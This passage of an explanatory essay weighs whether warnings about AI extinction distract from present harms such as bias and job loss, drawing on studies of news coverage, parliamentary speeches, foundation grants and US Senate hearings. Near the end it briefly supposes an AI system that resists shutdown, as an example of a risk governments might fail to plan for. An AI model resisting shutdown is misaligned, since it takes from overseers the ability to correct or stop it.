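About one article in 14 mentioned existential risk. Privacy and discrimination each appeared in nearly twice as many. The environment is the subject most likely to have been neglected, since there were almost four articles about existential risk for every one about energy, water or pollution. Right-leaning outlets accounted for some of that imbalance. 9.1% of their articles covered existential risk and 0.7% the environment, compared with 6.8% and 2.4% at left-leaning outlets.

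The figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues could not collect about three-quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and missing pages. They used a language model to sort the rest, but its labels often differed from those of the human coders, and they dropped the subjects on which it did worst. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page 20. Nobody knows whether editors would have replaced the extinction stories with more coverage of water use or of something unrelated, such as new phones.

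Narrower studies of American newspapers had similar results. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading dailies focused more on everyday uses and current impacts than on speculative futures. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that journalists at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal wrote most often about effects on society and the economy.

Talk of extinction can still set the tone of a debate even when it is only a part of it. *Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes research on three newspapers that all commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Readers may remember one such comparison longer than many careful articles about hiring software.

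### Lawmakers and funders

Politicians have been talking more about AI and work during the same years in which they heard the most about extinction. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, from January 2023 to April 2026. Speeches about AI and related technologies rose from 1.06% to 1.70% of the total, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two gives the growth in speeches about AI and work:

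2023: 1.06% × 18.0% ≈ 0.19% of all speeches

2026: 1.70% × 33.8% ≈ 0.57% of all speeches

That is a threefold increase. Speeches about AI on subjects other than work also grew, from about 0.87% to 1.13% of the total, so one subject did not simply replace the others. Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, so we can't tell from their data how much time that subject took up.

But their data do suggest that enthusiasm about AI's economic benefits competes with present harms for lawmakers' attention. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8% about regulating or restricting it, and only 2.3% about compensating those who lose out. Speakers from most parties outside the left presented AI mainly as an opportunity for work. A politician who wants to help laid-off translators probably has more trouble with colleagues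 excited about growth than with those who fear extinction.

Extinction did get onto the agenda in 2023, though. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) links that year's warnings to the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November and to new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on local air pollution. That is a fair explanation, but the other subjects still got less time at Bletchley.

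Policymakers mostly dealt with both present harms and extreme risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, lost jobs and more extreme dangers. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He signed a milder law on such risks in September 2025, and a law on companion chatbots two weeks later. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

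It is harder to judge whether talk of extinction has diverted money from work on present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for existential risk, cites a donation of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute as a sign of how much influence the subject has gained. It dates the donation to 2024, when it became widely known, but the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave the money in 2021, so the warnings of 2023 can't have diverted it from research on bias. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

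Late that year, a researcher in AI governance looked for signs that interest in existential risk was crowding out attention to present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Google searches for most present harms, and for people who campaign against them, did not clearly fall when interest in existential risk rose. Searches for copyright were an exception, but they still increased overall.

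The researcher called each piece of evidence weak and admitted that the statistical model of the searches left out other possible causes. Foundations can also take months to decide on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up by the time of the analysis. The analysis appeared on a forum where many members work on existential risk or donate to reduce it, and the researcher admitted to being closer to that side. Swoboda and colleagues rely on this analysis for much of their reply, and one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. People with the opposite stake should repeat the work with newer data.

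On the evidence so far, talk of extinction has taken up some of journalists' and lawmakers' time, and most of their time at one important summit. Nobody has shown that present harms got less attention overall as a result. The public opposition to data centres and classroom AI that Lennard describes grew during more than three years of prominent extinction warnings, so the warnings can't have distracted people much.

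### Who gets quoted about AI?

If companies benefit from the warnings, one reason could be that journalists already give the companies so much space. In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. According to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of articles focused on industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry provided 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

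(The institute's announcement says that a third of *articles* relied on industry sources. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, who directed the institute when he wrote, says that a third of the individual *sources* came from industry. Both descriptions show a large role for companies, but they are different measurements.)

Later research has found similar results. Nielsen cites a Canadian study in which few critical voices appeared in established media, and a review of 30 studies in which most coverage was positive and treated AI as an economic story. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* reports that 67% of the people quoted in The New York Times's AI coverage worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of those mentioned came from civil society organisations. The newspaper tended to present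 people from companies as experts on what the technology could do, and people outside the industry as sceptics. The 67% figure doesn't show that the share has doubled since 2018, because the two studies covered different newspapers and countries.

These studies measure how often journalists quote companies, not how often companies warn of extinction. Vicsek and colleagues found a more positive tone in articles where only developers or sellers discussed their own AI tools, so company sources mostly seem to make coverage more favorable. Companies already dominated British coverage five years before their leaders signed the extinction statement, so the statement can't have given them that position.

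### Do the warnings help companies?

Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026) makes the strongest case that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and serves AI companies. He is a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on the harms of automated decisions. He writes that American tobacco executives agreed in December 1953 to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research, and that the nuclear industry also played down its risks. AI executives, he argues, instead talk about a future danger so large that today's discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and suggest that only the people who build AI can manage that danger.

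*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists other ways critics say AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract customers and investors. A company can look responsible by asking for regulation of future systems while the ones it sells now go unregulated. Long debates about superintelligence also postpone awkward questions about copyright and surveillance.

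In a 2024 blog post summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that politicians also benefit from talk of existential risk, because they use it to draw attention away from their failure to deal with present problems. He thought such talk could also intensify an arms race between countries.

Some events fit the claim that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause and started his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech that September, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

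But that order of events doesn't show that the warning caused the weakening. Companies had plenty of commercial reasons to lobby against the Act, and the version the EU adopted in 2024 does regulate present uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but many academics signed it too, so it can't have been just a company message. AI researchers discussed a takeover by machines at Lake Como in 1972, before any of these companies existed.

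The evidence on investment is similarly mixed. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in September 2026 while the warnings were in the news.

A reputation for caution did not bring Anthropic much publicity at first, either. For *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), the media-monitoring firm Carma counted 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that Anthropic received 4% of the coverage of AI companies and OpenAI 22%. Among AI leaders, Altman received 33% of the coverage and Amodei 4%. Carma also found that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not earned it much more positive coverage than its rivals. Still, the company was approaching a valuation of $2 trillion by the following September, so the warnings can't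 have frightened investors away.

Many of the people who warn of extinction have acted against the companies' interests. Hinton left Google, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. Others want rules that would cost the industry a great deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that could delay superintelligence for decades, and acknowledges that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A few weeks earlier, tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a ban.

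Sincerity is only a partial defence, because critics also say that well-meaning academics can promote company interests unintentionally. Testing that claim means looking at the policies that follow from a warning. Voluntary commitments place little burden on companies. An expensive licence could protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. A ban on training more powerful models would hurt the leading companies most, unless it preserved their lead. Fear of extinction can support any of these policies, so it makes little sense to ask whether warnings serve companies without naming a policy.

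A company's motive for warning about extinction doesn't show that the warning is false. If an executive would talk about extinction whether or not the danger was real, the statement is poor evidence either way, and a listener should judge the argument instead. The argument about loss of control has the same merits whether Altman or Hinton makes it.

### Reassurance can serve companies too

Companies can also gain by telling people not to worry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six US Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Most witnesses came from the technology industry, though the exact share is unclear because the paper gives the total as both 21 and 16. Industry witnesses repeatedly told senators that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that strict rules would help China. William Dally, chief scientist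 of the chip company Nvidia, said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle".

Senators repeated much of this. Altman had admitted that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Senators did express fear, but the belief that AI was unstoppable did more to protect the companies than the fear did. The hearings also covered present harms, with one of the six about journalism and another about election deepfakes.

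The same testimony can include both a warning and a promise. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, told senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. The charge that warnings advertise the product is most convincing here, because both messages assume that AI will become immensely powerful. But the charge applies at least as well to the promises, which companies make far more often.

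Some company leaders have also used the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday at the time of the Bletchley summit. Both companies had models to sell or promote, and strict rules on powerful AI could have made that harder. This commercial interest doesn't make Clegg or Gomez wrong, just as having shareholders doesn't make Altman's warnings wrong.

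In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare texts by people who fear extinction, people who want faster development and people who stress present injustice. They argue that each group's story can narrow the policies governments consider. A government may neglect biased welfare software if it thinks only about extinction, or have no plan for a system that resists shutdown if it thinks only about present bias.

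The evidence partly supports the claim that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Companies are heavily represented in AI news, as they were in the Senate hearings, and some warnings have let them look responsible while giving up little. But the evidence does not support the claim that extinction talk is mainly a company strategy, since scientists raised the danger first and many of those who repeat it are asking governments to stop the companies' most ambitious work.
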